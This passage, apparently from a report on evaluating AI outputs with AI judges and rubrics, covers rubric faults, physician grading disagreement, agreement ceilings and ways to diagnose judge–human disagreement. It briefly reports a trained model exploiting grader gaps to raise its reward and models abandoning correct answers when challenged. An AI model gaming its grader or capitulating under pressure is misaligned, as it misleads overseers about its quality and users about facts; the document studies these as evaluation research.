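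When a prompt leaves a threshold unstated, judges sometimes give a score that the scale does not include. To prepare the labels for their citation test, Leung and colleagues had six AI judges make 1,248 decisions, and the judges disagreed on 378. In 29% of those 378, at least one judge gave a score of 0.5, although the prompt specified either 1 or 0. This was probably because a page supported only part of a claim and the prompt had no rule for scoring partial support.

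These disagreements were among AI judges, so we cannot infer from them how often a judge and a person would differ over partial support. They do show how someone can unknowingly decide whether partial support is enough. When Leung and colleagues converted scores into verdicts, they counted 0.5 or above as a pass. A page that a judge considered half adequate therefore passed because of a rounding rule in the software, which the criterion did not mention.

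Scales with more than two levels have more boundaries to define. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software toolkit for grading with rubrics and tests it on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference level exactly in 38% to 58% of cases but came within one level in 85% to 93%. Apparently it could distinguish better replies from worse ones but placed the boundaries between levels differently from the reference. It also tended to choose the ends of the scales, so better definitions of the levels might not remove all the disagreement.

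### A taxonomy of rubric failures

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tried to classify the faults in rubrics systematically. Three experts worked through 85 rubrics in four rounds of 25, 25, 25 and 10. The rubrics came from five collections, two written or curated by experts and three generated by language models.

In the first round, the experts wrote open-ended criticisms, and GPT-5.2 proposed an initial list of categories based on them. In later rounds, the experts labelled new rubrics using the current list and noted faults it didn't cover and definitions that were hard to apply. After each round, they met to revise the list. They stopped when new rubrics no longer seemed to require new categories or substantial changes.

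The resulting eight failure categories fall into three groups. Reliability failures make grading inconsistent, content validity failures make the rubric measure the wrong thing or leave something out, and consequential validity failures make the rubric's scores less useful. The table gives the share of pairwise comparisons on which the experts agreed and the average Cohen's kappa.

| Group | Category | Fault | Agreement | Kappa |
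|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without explaining them | 86.7% | 0.59 |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Combines demands in a way that prevents consistent partial credit | 86.7% | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without the means to make it | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 80.0% | 0.57 |
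| Content validity | Missing criteria | Omits a requirement of the task | 86.7% | 0.69 |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | Allows a poor response to earn a top score | 93.3% | 0.74 |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Gives good and bad responses similar scores | 93.3% | 0.86 |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Scores the same thing more than once | 86.7% | 0.70 |

Qi and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.64, although the eight values in the table average about 0.68. Either figure is respectable for judgements of this kind, but the sample was probably very small. They measured agreement in a final round of annotation, and the fourth round contained only 10 rubrics. Comparing three experts in pairs on 10 rubrics would give 30 comparisons per category, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 30. If so, changing one label could move a category's agreement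 by several percentage points.

Only some of the categories describe underspecification. "Subjective" covers undefined terms and many unstated thresholds. A rubric can avoid this label by giving a rule, such as that an explanation counts as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. "Non-atomic" covers criteria that combine several demands, and "missing criteria" covers some of the cases a rubric doesn't address. Redundancy and hackability are different faults, because a rubric with either one may still settle every case.

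"Ungrounded" covers two different problems. The judge may lack information, as when a criterion requires invoice totals to be correct but the judge doesn't have the right totals. Or the criterion may have no definite meaning yet, as with "exactly 20 pages", where someone has to decide on the page size and font.

None of the eight categories covers conflicting demands with no priority between them. The annotator instructions mention a "self-contradictory" category, but the final list omits it. A nine-category version of the taxonomy, based on the same 85 rubrics, also omits it. That version separates "misaligned" from "rigid", drops "low signal" and adds a category for badly distributed points. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a checklist of common faults, but a rubric with no labels may still be unclear.

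The experts found subjective wording in 52.6% of the human-written rubrics and 86.7% of the generated ones. But faults in a rubric do not necessarily produce many disagreements. In the two collections that recorded both human and judge preferences between responses, Qi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.162 between the number of faults and disagreement, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The count includes all eight categories of fault, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of unclear wording.

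AI models are not yet good at finding these faults by themselves. Dixit and Hosseini had five models apply the taxonomy to the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional. Individual models called between 11.4% and 29.6% of the criteria non-atomic. The models agreed little on which criteria had each type of fault, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30. Yet they agreed closely when they used the same criteria to grade responses, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.88.

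### Do some types of criterion cause more disagreement?

A team can find unclear criteria by counting how often graders disagree on each one, rather than by asking a model which ones look unclear. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with ResearcherBench, in which AI research tools answer 65 questions and judges check the answers against 931 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded answers from three tools and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time.

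Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria into overlapping types by keyword. The judges disagreed 27.9% of the time on criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% on criteria that called for lists or depth of treatment. Two graders can check whether an answer names three methods, but they may disagree about what counts as a critical assessment of them.

Some of the disagreement may come from different thresholds. Gemini gave all three research tools higher scores than Claude did, for instance 0.77 against 0.62 for OpenAI's tool. This suggests that Gemini applied a lower threshold, although it could also have missed more faults.

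These rates do not show that rewriting the critical-analysis criteria would help. Judging an analysis may be harder than checking a list, in which case a better judge would help more than clearer wording. Experts might also disagree about the quality of an analysis however carefully the criteria define it. Both graders in the comparison were AI models, so it can't show which explanation is right. The rates are useful for deciding which criteria to examine first.

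### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues found a difficulty with trying to avoid these problems by thinking hard about the criteria before grading starts. They built a tool called EvalGen and studied how nine people who develop products with language models used it.

EvalGen suggests criteria for a task, and the user can edit them. It then generates several possible checks for each criterion, some in code and some as prompts for an AI judge. Meanwhile the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks. The participants used it to assess outputs in which a model had identified people, organisations and other named things in tweets.

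The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift". Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unanticipated failures, and they reinterpreted existing criteria in light of what the model produced. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen, so they could not have been complete at the start. Carter's discovery that he had judged edge cases inconsistently fits the same pattern.

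The study had nine participants and one task, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is. Not every change is an improvement, either. Someone who relaxes a criterion after reading thirty mediocre outputs may have realised that the original demand was unreasonable, or may just have become used to mediocre work. We can't tell which from the labels alone, and that is a good reason to ask people why they changed their minds.

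The finding is evidence that underspecified criteria are not always the result of poor drafting. The shop's owner could not have written down a view about late parcels without ever having thought about them. Careful drafting captures views that people already hold but haven't written down, but they usually need to consider specific cases to form new ones.

### Can any text settle every case?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules stated in general words always have unclear cases, a feature he called "open texture". In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he discusses a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether a toy car with an electric motor counts as a vehicle.

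He gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove it. The people who make a rule cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the circumstances they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles was probably thinking of peace and quiet, not of whether to accept a little noise so that children can enjoy themselves. When a case like the toy car arises, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim of the rule more definite.

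The same argument applies to criteria for an AI judge. Suppose the shop deals with late parcels by adding "unless the customer posted the item before the deadline". A customer then leaves a parcel in a locker on the evening of day 30, and the courier collects it the next morning. The new clause settled the earlier case, but it is unclear whether the customer "posted" this parcel on day 30 or day 31. Another clause could define "posted", but its general words would have unclear cases too, so no finite list of clauses can settle every case.

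The best reply is that a criterion needs to settle only the cases that occur often or matter a great deal. Hart himself recognised that most decisions under a good rule are easy. If the locker problem affects one reply in 10,000, leaving it open puts five verdicts in 50,000 in doubt. The shop can accept that or ask a person to rule on the five. A gap over postage that affected 2% of replies would put 1,000 verdicts in doubt and would clearly be worth closing.

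This reply seems right to me as practical policy, but a team can apply it only if it knows which cases are common.

A sample of 200 replies has about a 13% chance of missing a problem that affects one reply in 100, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects one in 1,000. A rare problem may also be serious. For example, telling a customer to post back a phone with a swollen battery is dangerous, even if few customers ask about this.

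Frequencies can also change, particularly when the verdicts serve as reward in training. A model rewarded for replies that fall into a gap in the criterion will produce more of them. Goel and colleagues observed something similar late in training, when the model's scores from its own grader kept rising but a stronger grader's scores stopped keeping pace, and the model's plans contained more superfluous detail. The weaker grader may have been making plain errors, so this isn't clear evidence of a gap in the rubric, but it shows why a team can't assume that a rare kind of output will stay rare.

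### When the judge chooses a reading

A criterion's owner may leave a term open on purpose. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, for example, because no one could list every careless act. A shop might likewise ask for "a helpful tone" and trust its staff to recognise one. This works if the people applying the term can discuss doubtful cases or refer them to someone with authority.

An AI judge may not flag such cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the concern that a language model silently adopts one reading of an ambiguous term. The judge marks the postage reply "fail", and the dashboard records it the same way as a reply with the wrong deadline. If the shop acts on the figures, it is in effect treating the omission of postage terms as a fault under its policy, although its owner never decided that it should be one.

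If an AI judge gives the same verdict in ten runs, its reading of the criterion is stable, but the wording may still permit other readings. A human grader working alone can also apply one reading consistently, though to far fewer replies.

Using several models exposes some of the ambiguity, as the 378 contested citation decisions show, but it misses any case where the models share a reading. The judge's explanation may reveal which reading it used, but explanations can be inaccurate. Autorubric lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. This might help, although Rao and Callison-Burch intended that option for submissions with too little information, not for criteria with two meanings.

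A more direct check is to give the judge cases where the possible readings lead to different verdicts. For the returns criterion, the team could write two replies that give the right deadline and are identical except that only one includes the postage terms. If the judge passes only the reply with those terms, it is treating postage as part of "the correct return policy", and the owner can decide whether the shop wants that.

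## Cases on which competent people differ

Once the owner says whether a correct return policy includes the postage terms, competent graders should all give the postage reply the same verdict. Other disagreements would remain after that kind of clarification. Suppose a customer writes that her father has died and asks whether she can return the shoes he ordered. The assistant gives the right deadline and address in two brisk sentences, and graders must judge whether a customer in her position would find the reply considerate. Two graders could both understand the messages and the criterion and still disagree, because one thinks a grieving person wants only the facts and the other thinks a reply without sympathy is cold.

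Some differences persist even when the wording is clear and everyone has the same information. They can arise because people want different things or weigh the same facts differently. Two doctors may agree that a headache has a one-in-500 chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether a reply should recommend going to hospital tonight.

The shop could make the labels match by adding a rule that a reply must express sympathy when a customer mentions a death. The grader who preferred the brisk reply would then fail it, but she and the customers who share her taste would still prefer it. Whether this matters depends on the criterion's purpose. If the criterion states a house rule, it was merely underspecified before, and the owner's ruling settles the case. If it is meant to measure how customers will take the reply, the owner can't decide that, and the new rule substitutes the easier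 question of whether the reply expresses sympathy.

### Physicians grading medical replies

Two differing labels don't show that the graders would keep disagreeing, because one grader may have slipped or read the criterion in an unintended way. The HealthBench data show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart afterwards. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 pass-or-fail judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one AI reply in one medical conversation, graded on one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

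Much of the physicians' 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. They passed 77% of the replies they graded, and two graders passing replies at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If every case had two graders, as 94.1% did, the observed agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.36.

To find out where the differences come from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 and treated each label as a sum:

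label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is how lenient a physician is in general, and the criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to pass. The model divides the total variance of the labels, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, among the three varying parts.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
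| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the share of disputed cases by just 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance in labels as noise in the physicians' judgement. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies. If two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, the labels vary although nobody disagrees. Two labels for the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so disagreement on 22.5% of cases contributes about 0.11. By this rough calculation, about a quarter of the remainder reflects real differences between replies, so the 81.8% should not be read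 as the share of disagreement that nobody can explain.

A second model predicts whether the physicians split on a case. The criterion accounts for 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance in this model, or 6.9% in a version designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Knowing the criterion helps little in predicting a split because physicians disagree at broadly similar rates across criteria. When the criteria are grouped by subject, the rate of disagreement ranges from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking context. The criterion is more useful for predicting whether a reply will pass, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

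Differences between criteria can be useful even when these percentages are small. A share of 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in dispute rates across criteria, so a criterion one standard deviation above average would have a rate of about 31% instead of 23%.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise the limit on agreement. Their data can't show this, because they only compare existing criteria with one another. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the variation, even if vagueness had caused every dispute. To test the conclusion, someone would have to rewrite the criteria and have physicians grade the replies again.

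One result does look like a difference of judgement. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each combination of physician and criterion, it apparently absorbed about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. This suggests that individual physicians apply particular criteria consistently in their own way, as they would if some cared more than others about caution or plain speaking. The effect is about three times as large as that of general leniency. However, a physician who consistently misread a criterion would produce the same pattern.

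### Missing information and medical uncertainty

One would naturally expect physicians to disagree where medicine itself is uncertain. HealthBench can be used to test this because a separate group process had already sorted some of its conversations by type of uncertainty. Uncertainty is reducible if it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which more information could resolve, and irreducible if the medicine itself is ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases from 711 of these conversations.

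| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the share of cases that are disputed divided by the share that are not. They are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, for cases with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, for cases with none, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, although the interval does not rule out a modest one.

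The result makes sense because physicians can be uncertain about the medicine and still agree on what a good reply should say. For example, they may not know which of two treatments works better, yet agree that the reply should tell the patient that the evidence is divided. But if a user asks whether it is safe to double a dose and doesn't name the drug, one physician may accept general advice, while another fails any reply that doesn't ask which drug it is.

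Fuller conversations probably would not remove most disputes. The physicians still split on 13% of the cases with no tagged uncertainty, and the tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The reported comparison also does not hold the criterion constant. Unclear conversations may more often call for criteria about seeking context, which were the most disputed group, so those criteria could account for some of the effect.

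A larger gap is that no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI replies are even half as inconsistent, many of the splits come from individual physicians' changeable verdicts rather than lasting differences between physicians. The physicians also didn't discuss their disagreements, so the 22.5% mixes persistent differences with label errors and underspecified criteria. But using two graders also misses many cases that divide physicians. If 30% of physicians would fail a reply, two chosen at random will disagree about it only 42% of the time.

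### The agreement ceiling

Where people differ, no judge can match all of them. Suppose that a share *p* of competent people would pass a reply, and that the human label comes from one of them chosen at random. A judge that passes the reply matches the label with probability *p*, and a judge that fails it matches with probability 1 − *p*. The best any judge can do is side with the majority:

best judge = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

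Two people chosen at random match if both pass the reply or both fail it:

two people = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two random people can't match each other more often than the best judge matches a random person. Their match rate is an average of *p* and 1 − *p*, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p* themselves, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the best judge's rate. On a reply that divides people 70 to 30, the best judge matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people match 58% of the time.

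The agreement ceiling is the best judge's rate averaged over all the cases. If people are unanimous on 80% of cases and split 70 to 30 on the rest, then:

ceiling = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 94%

human–human agreement = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.58 = 91.6%

If the 200 replies about returns followed this pattern, we would expect even the best judge to differ from the human label on 12 of them, whatever its prompt.

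A judge that reached 93% on these cases would agree with people more often than they agree with one another, by siding with the majority on nearly every reply. A person who did the same would score just as well, and the majority may be wrong, so the score doesn't mean that the judge grades better than a person.

Human–human agreement is therefore not the ceiling, and a team that treats it as one may stop revising too early. The same rate of agreement can also correspond to different ceilings. The physicians in HealthBench agreed on about 77.5% of cases. If every case split physicians 87% to 13%, pairs would agree about that often and the ceiling would be 87%. If physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the rest, pairs would agree just as often, but the ceiling would be 77.5%.

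Two labels per case aren't enough to distinguish these situations, and a third would not help much. With four labels, about 8% of cases would split two against two in the first situation and 17% in the second.

HealthBench found that GPT-4.1, acting as judge, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas think the model's score probably reflects disagreement among the physicians more than any weakness in the model. They may be right, but a judge that only matches the rate of agreement between physicians could still be almost ten points below the ceiling.

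Correcting careless labels raises the ceiling, and so does clarifying a criterion that graders had read in two ways. Using the majority verdict of three people as each label also raises it. If 70% of people would pass a reply, a majority of three will pass it 78% of the time. In the example, this raises the ceiling from 94% to almost 96%, even though people disagree as much as before.

### A company's rules and the public's preferences

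In returns and medicine, the graders at least share a trade. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar comparison with members of the public, on questions where OpenAI expected them to differ. The comparison tested the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

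People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% isn't comparable with the 84% in the returns example, because it measures agreement on the order of replies, while the 84% measures agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts.

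The agreement depends on the ranking model as well as the document. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. Where the Spec left room for interpretation, the model may have relied on what people tend to like, and the agreement would then make the Spec look closer to people's preferences than it is.

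OpenAI sorted its proposed edits to the Spec into two types. A clarification applied when people wanted something that fitted the existing principles but the wording allowed another reading. In this report's terms, the criterion was underspecified. A change of principle applied when people wanted something the Spec did not support. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

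One clarification concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content. The adopted wording allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. A vendor's summary is weak evidence by itself, but the same wording appears in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

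Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI turned this down because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The October Spec keeps the restriction even for a user who describes himself and asks the assistant to change his view. Otherwise, anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. A large share of participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it was moving in that direction, but it deferred the change until it had better safeguards.

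The study doesn't establish that the public and OpenAI would persistently disagree about tailored persuasion. OpenAI points out that participants gave their own preferences on particular prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects such as mass political targeting. Someone who would enjoy a tailored argument might well oppose the practice after thinking about a campaign that sends out ten million of them. OpenAI would have had to share its concerns with the participants and ask again to find out whether they still disagreed, and it did not put the final proposals to them.

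### What CoVal adds

Rankings show which reply people preferred but not what they valued in it. The participants also rated and wrote criteria for each prompt, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released as a dataset. Ratings ran from −10, for something a reply should avoid, to +10, for something it should do. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

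CoVal's rubrics come in two versions. CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, under one criterion the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and under another it should include the relevant Islamic context. Both criteria had positive average ratings. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with each other. For this question, it drops the criterion on religious context but requires the reply to mention gender equality, although one participant had wanted the reply limited to the economic advantages. CoVal-core is easier to apply because its makers have already decided some of the disputes.

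Hitzig and colleagues tested how well scores based on the criteria predicted people's preferences between new replies to 140 prompts. The test had 982 participants, 297 of them new to the project. When two replies had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

The agreement ceiling helps explain how both figures can be true. If people typically split 70 to 30 over a pair of replies, a score that matches the majority's preference three times in four will agree with a randomly chosen person on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60%, of comparisons. This is only an illustration, since real pairs won't all split people the same way, but it shows that the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the criteria were poor.

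CoVal-core, which leaves out the conflicting criteria, predicted the crowd's order as well as CoVal-full did, at 76% against 75%. Because this test uses the average order, it provides little evidence about how well CoVal-core represents people whose preferences differ from the average, and their criteria are the most likely to be removed. When preferences are split, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different groups, since any single score then represents a particular compromise.

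### One label from several people

A team that wants one label also needs a compromise when two graders disagree. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DRIP-R*, with questions much like those in the returns example. They built 40 return requests around unclear passages in Amazon's published policy, such as the requirement that items be in "unused condition", and had AI agents resolve the requests in conversation with simulated customers. Every request had at least two defensible outcomes, such as a full refund and a refusal.

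Four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of 400 scenarios. Some of this disagreement was instability, since three runs of the same model agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. Much of it probably reflects underspecified terms such as "unused", which Amazon could define.

To calibrate their AI judge, Borkakoty and colleagues had three experts score conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as policy support, with two experts on each conversation. The pairs gave the same score 23% of the time and came within one point 72% of the time. The two experts and an adjudicator then discussed the scores and recorded one consensus label. On conversations held back for testing, the judge came within one point of the consensus 84% of the time, more often than the experts had come within one point of each other. Coming within one point is easy on a five-point scale, though,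 because a judge that always answered 3 would miss only the 1s and 5s.

Discussion between experts can uncover a missed fact, making the consensus better than either original score. It can also favour the more senior or more stubborn expert, and readers can't tell from the recorded label which happened. Keeping the original scores next to the consensus takes almost no effort and preserves evidence of the disagreement.

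Mechanical tie-breaks are easier to inspect, but they also affect the result. In the ceiling example, 40 of the 200 replies about returns would divide people, with 70% passing each reply and 30% failing it. Suppose two people grade each of these replies. If the team takes the more generous label whenever they differ, a reply fails only when both graders fail it, which happens 9% of the time, so about 36 of the 40 pass. If the team takes the stricter label, a reply passes only when both graders pass it, and about 20 do. The choice of rule alone changes the assistant's overall pass rate by about eight percentage points.

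A forced choice can create a disagreement where there was none. Rating indeterminacy means that a person could reasonably accept more than one verdict on a case. If ten graders all think a borderline reply could either pass or fail, and each picks a verdict at random, any two will agree only half the time, although their opinions are identical. A judge that matched five of the ten would look unreliable without good reason. Asking graders whether they would also accept the other verdict reveals the indeterminacy. Borkakoty and colleagues did something similar for ten of their tasks, asking two people to mark every outcome they found plausible. The two still disagreed substantially, so letting people choose several answers doesn't always make them agree.

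### One owner or a spread of views

When competent people keep disagreeing, a team can let one person decide, as Honeycomb did with its single expert, or collect labels from many people and record how those labels vary.

The case for one owner is strongest when the criterion expresses a decision that someone has the authority to make. A shop may choose how generous to be with late parcels, and its customers' opinions don't change the policy. An owner can also answer for the choice and reverse it later. With a fixed standard, a disagreement is evidence of a problem the team can fix. If twelve graders each apply their own standard, the team may spend weeks adjusting the judge to match whoever labeled that week's sample.

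When one person decides the labels, the labels don't show how many competent people would have chosen differently. That person's preferences can then be mistaken for a measurement, which matters more when the system serves people who had no say in choosing that person. One reason OpenAI gave for its public study was that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The study gave OpenAI a wider range of advice, but the company still decided which proposals to adopt.

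Keeping the spread of human labels lets a team distinguish a judge that is plainly wrong from one that agreed with a minority of experts, as Borgohain and Mariathas argue. If 100 people label a reply, a verdict shared by 2 of them is probably a mistake, while one shared by 40 reflects a real difference of opinion. The team can also compare a judge's confidence with how people divided. If 70% of people would pass a reply, a judge that reports a 70% chance of a pass is more informative than one that is certain, even though both would record the same verdict.

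The main objection to preserving the spread of labels is cost. Two labels per case, the usual number in HealthBench, are too few to estimate the spread on any one case, and a shop can't afford to hire 50 graders for every reply. Some of the spread also comes from carelessness, so preserving all of it would count misclicks as real differences of opinion. Even a well-measured spread doesn't settle what the assistant should write. The assistant has to send a grieving customer one reply, and somebody has to choose whether that reply includes condolences.

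Annotation researchers call labels prescriptive when graders apply a rule whether or not they like it, and descriptive when graders report their own view. The criterion should determine which kind a team collects. "The reply gives the customer the correct return policy" needs prescriptive labels and an owner for the rule, while "Customers would find the reply considerate" needs descriptive labels from people who resemble the customers. Graders need to know which kind the team wants. Otherwise one may apply the shop's rule while another gives a personal opinion, and the team can't interpret their disagreement.

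Most teams will need an owner for most criteria, since they have to act on the verdicts. They can still ask several people to label a small random sample without seeing the owner's ruling or the judge's verdict. With five labels on each of 50 replies, a team would see roughly how often people disagree and on which subjects. If four of the five disagree with the owner about the shoes, the owner can still keep the rule, but now knows that most of them would not have chosen it.

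## Finding the cause of each disagreement

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. A team can repair the judge, correct the label, ask the criterion's owner for a ruling, or accept that competent people differ. Someone has to read the cases to identify the cause, because a spreadsheet of verdicts records every disagreement the same way, as one pass and one fail.

### Reading the cases

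The team first collects every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, which can contain mistakes that the judge and the labeller share. It shuffles the cases together and hides both verdicts, because a reader who knows a case is disputed will look harder for a fault in the reply.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests that experts reviewing outputs start with about 30 examples and continue until no new kinds of failure appear. The same rule is reasonable when there are too many disagreements to read them all. A problem that causes one in ten disagreements has only a 4% chance of being missed in 30 cases, but a problem that causes one in fifty has a 55% chance.

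The reader also needs enough information to decide the case. The same guide recommends putting it all on one screen, including facts about the user, the state of the system at the time and a way to check the answer. For the returns replies, that means the purchase, the customer's country and the policy in force on the day.

Before opening the judge's reasons, the reader writes down a verdict and the fact and words of the criterion that decide it. For example, the reader might write, "Fail, because the shop deducts a return fee and the reply doesn't mention it. This depends on whether 'the correct return policy' includes the fee." The reader then opens the two verdicts and any reasons given for them. If these change the reader's mind, the reader adds a second note and keeps the first.

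A sample critique in the guide shows why a note is more useful than a verdict alone. An assistant cancels a customer's flight on request without asking for confirmation. The expert passes the reply because it did what the customer wanted, but calls the missing confirmation a critical oversight. If a judge failed a similar reply for the missing confirmation, the verdicts wouldn't show that the judge and the expert had noticed the same fault and weighed it differently.

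After finishing the notes, the reader groups them by what happened, such as "leaves out the fee" or "ignores the holiday extension", and only then assigns causes. The right cause is the one whose removal would make the two verdicts agree. Finally, the reader counts the false passes and false fails in each group separately.

### How the judge's reasons can mislead a reader

A judge's explanation directs the reader's attention to the points it mentions. Suppose a reply leaves out the return fee, and the judge passes it because it "states the 30-day deadline, explains how to get a label and gives the right address". All three points are true, so a reader who checks only those will miss the omission. A reader can just as easily accept a false statement such as "No fee applies to this item", because it sounds like something the judge has looked up.

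The evidence that such explanations sway people who check judges is indirect. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. The participants were taking advice rather than auditing grades, and the result is as much a reason to examine a judge's explanation as to avoid it. The review by Atasoy and colleagues can't settle the question either, because all its reviewers could read the models' reasons.

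Writing the first note before reading the explanation is an easy precaution, and it lets the team count how many verdicts changed afterwards and in which direction. A better check is to hide the explanation for a random half of the cases and compare how often readers side with the judge in each half. With 32 disagreements, this comparison would detect only a very large effect, but the team can pool results from several rounds.

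### Tests that separate the causes

Many disagreements need no test because the reader can look up the answer, as when the policy gives 30 days and the reply gives 14. The table lists six tests for the rest, but none can identify a cause with certainty.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the judge again on the same reply | The verdict changes | Judge error or underspecified criterion | The case may be borderline on any reading |
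| | The verdict stays the same | Any of the four | – |
| Get a second blind label | It matches the first label | Judge error | Both people may apply an unwritten rule or share a mistake |
| | It matches the judge | Label error | The criterion may leave the case open |
| Ask each side which words decide the case | Both cite the same words and read them differently | Underspecified criterion | Either side may have invented its reason afterwards |
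| | One side relies on a condition that isn't in the text | An error by that side | The owner may want that condition |
| Supply the missing fact | The verdicts come together | An error by the side that lacked the fact | Any added text may change a judge's verdict |
| Give the judge the owner's one-sentence ruling and try similar cases | The judge gets them right | Underspecified criterion | The ruling may repeat a rule that the judge had overlooked |
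| | The judge still gets them wrong | Judge error | The ruling may be unclear too |
| Let the human raters discuss the case | One notices a missed detail and they agree | Label error | One may simply have given in |
| | They settle what a word means and agree | Underspecified criterion | The owner may want a different meaning |
| | They still differ | Persistent difference | The definition may still be vague |

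A second blind label gives only limited evidence about the cause of a disagreement. Suppose that a second person gives the correct verdict 95% of the time when the criterion settles a case, and is equally likely to pass or fail the reply when it doesn't. The 32 disagreements about returns consist of 11 judge errors, 5 label errors and 16 cases in the other two categories. The second label would match the first on about 19 of the 32, but only about 10 of those would be judge errors. It would match the judge on about 13, of which about 5 would be label errors.

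The second person may also know rules that the written criterion leaves out. If two Honeycomb employees had both applied Phillip Carter's unwritten ten-hour minimum, their labels would have matched and the judge would have looked wrong, although nobody had given it the rule. A competent outsider who has only the written criterion and the relevant facts is a better check on the criterion's wording.

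When asking the judge which words decided a case, the team should use a neutral question in a fresh run, because challenging its verdict in the same conversation tests how it responds to pressure. Alnasser and colleagues had 14 AI models answer questions and then told them, in various ways, that they were wrong. The models abandoned or replaced their original claim in about 17% of responses, although about 96% of their first answers to factual questions had been correct. The rate of abandonment ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to about 40% for a small DeepSeek model. When the models apologized, they left their claim unchanged 59% of the time. A judge that says it misread a criterion after being challenged may therefore have read it correctly.

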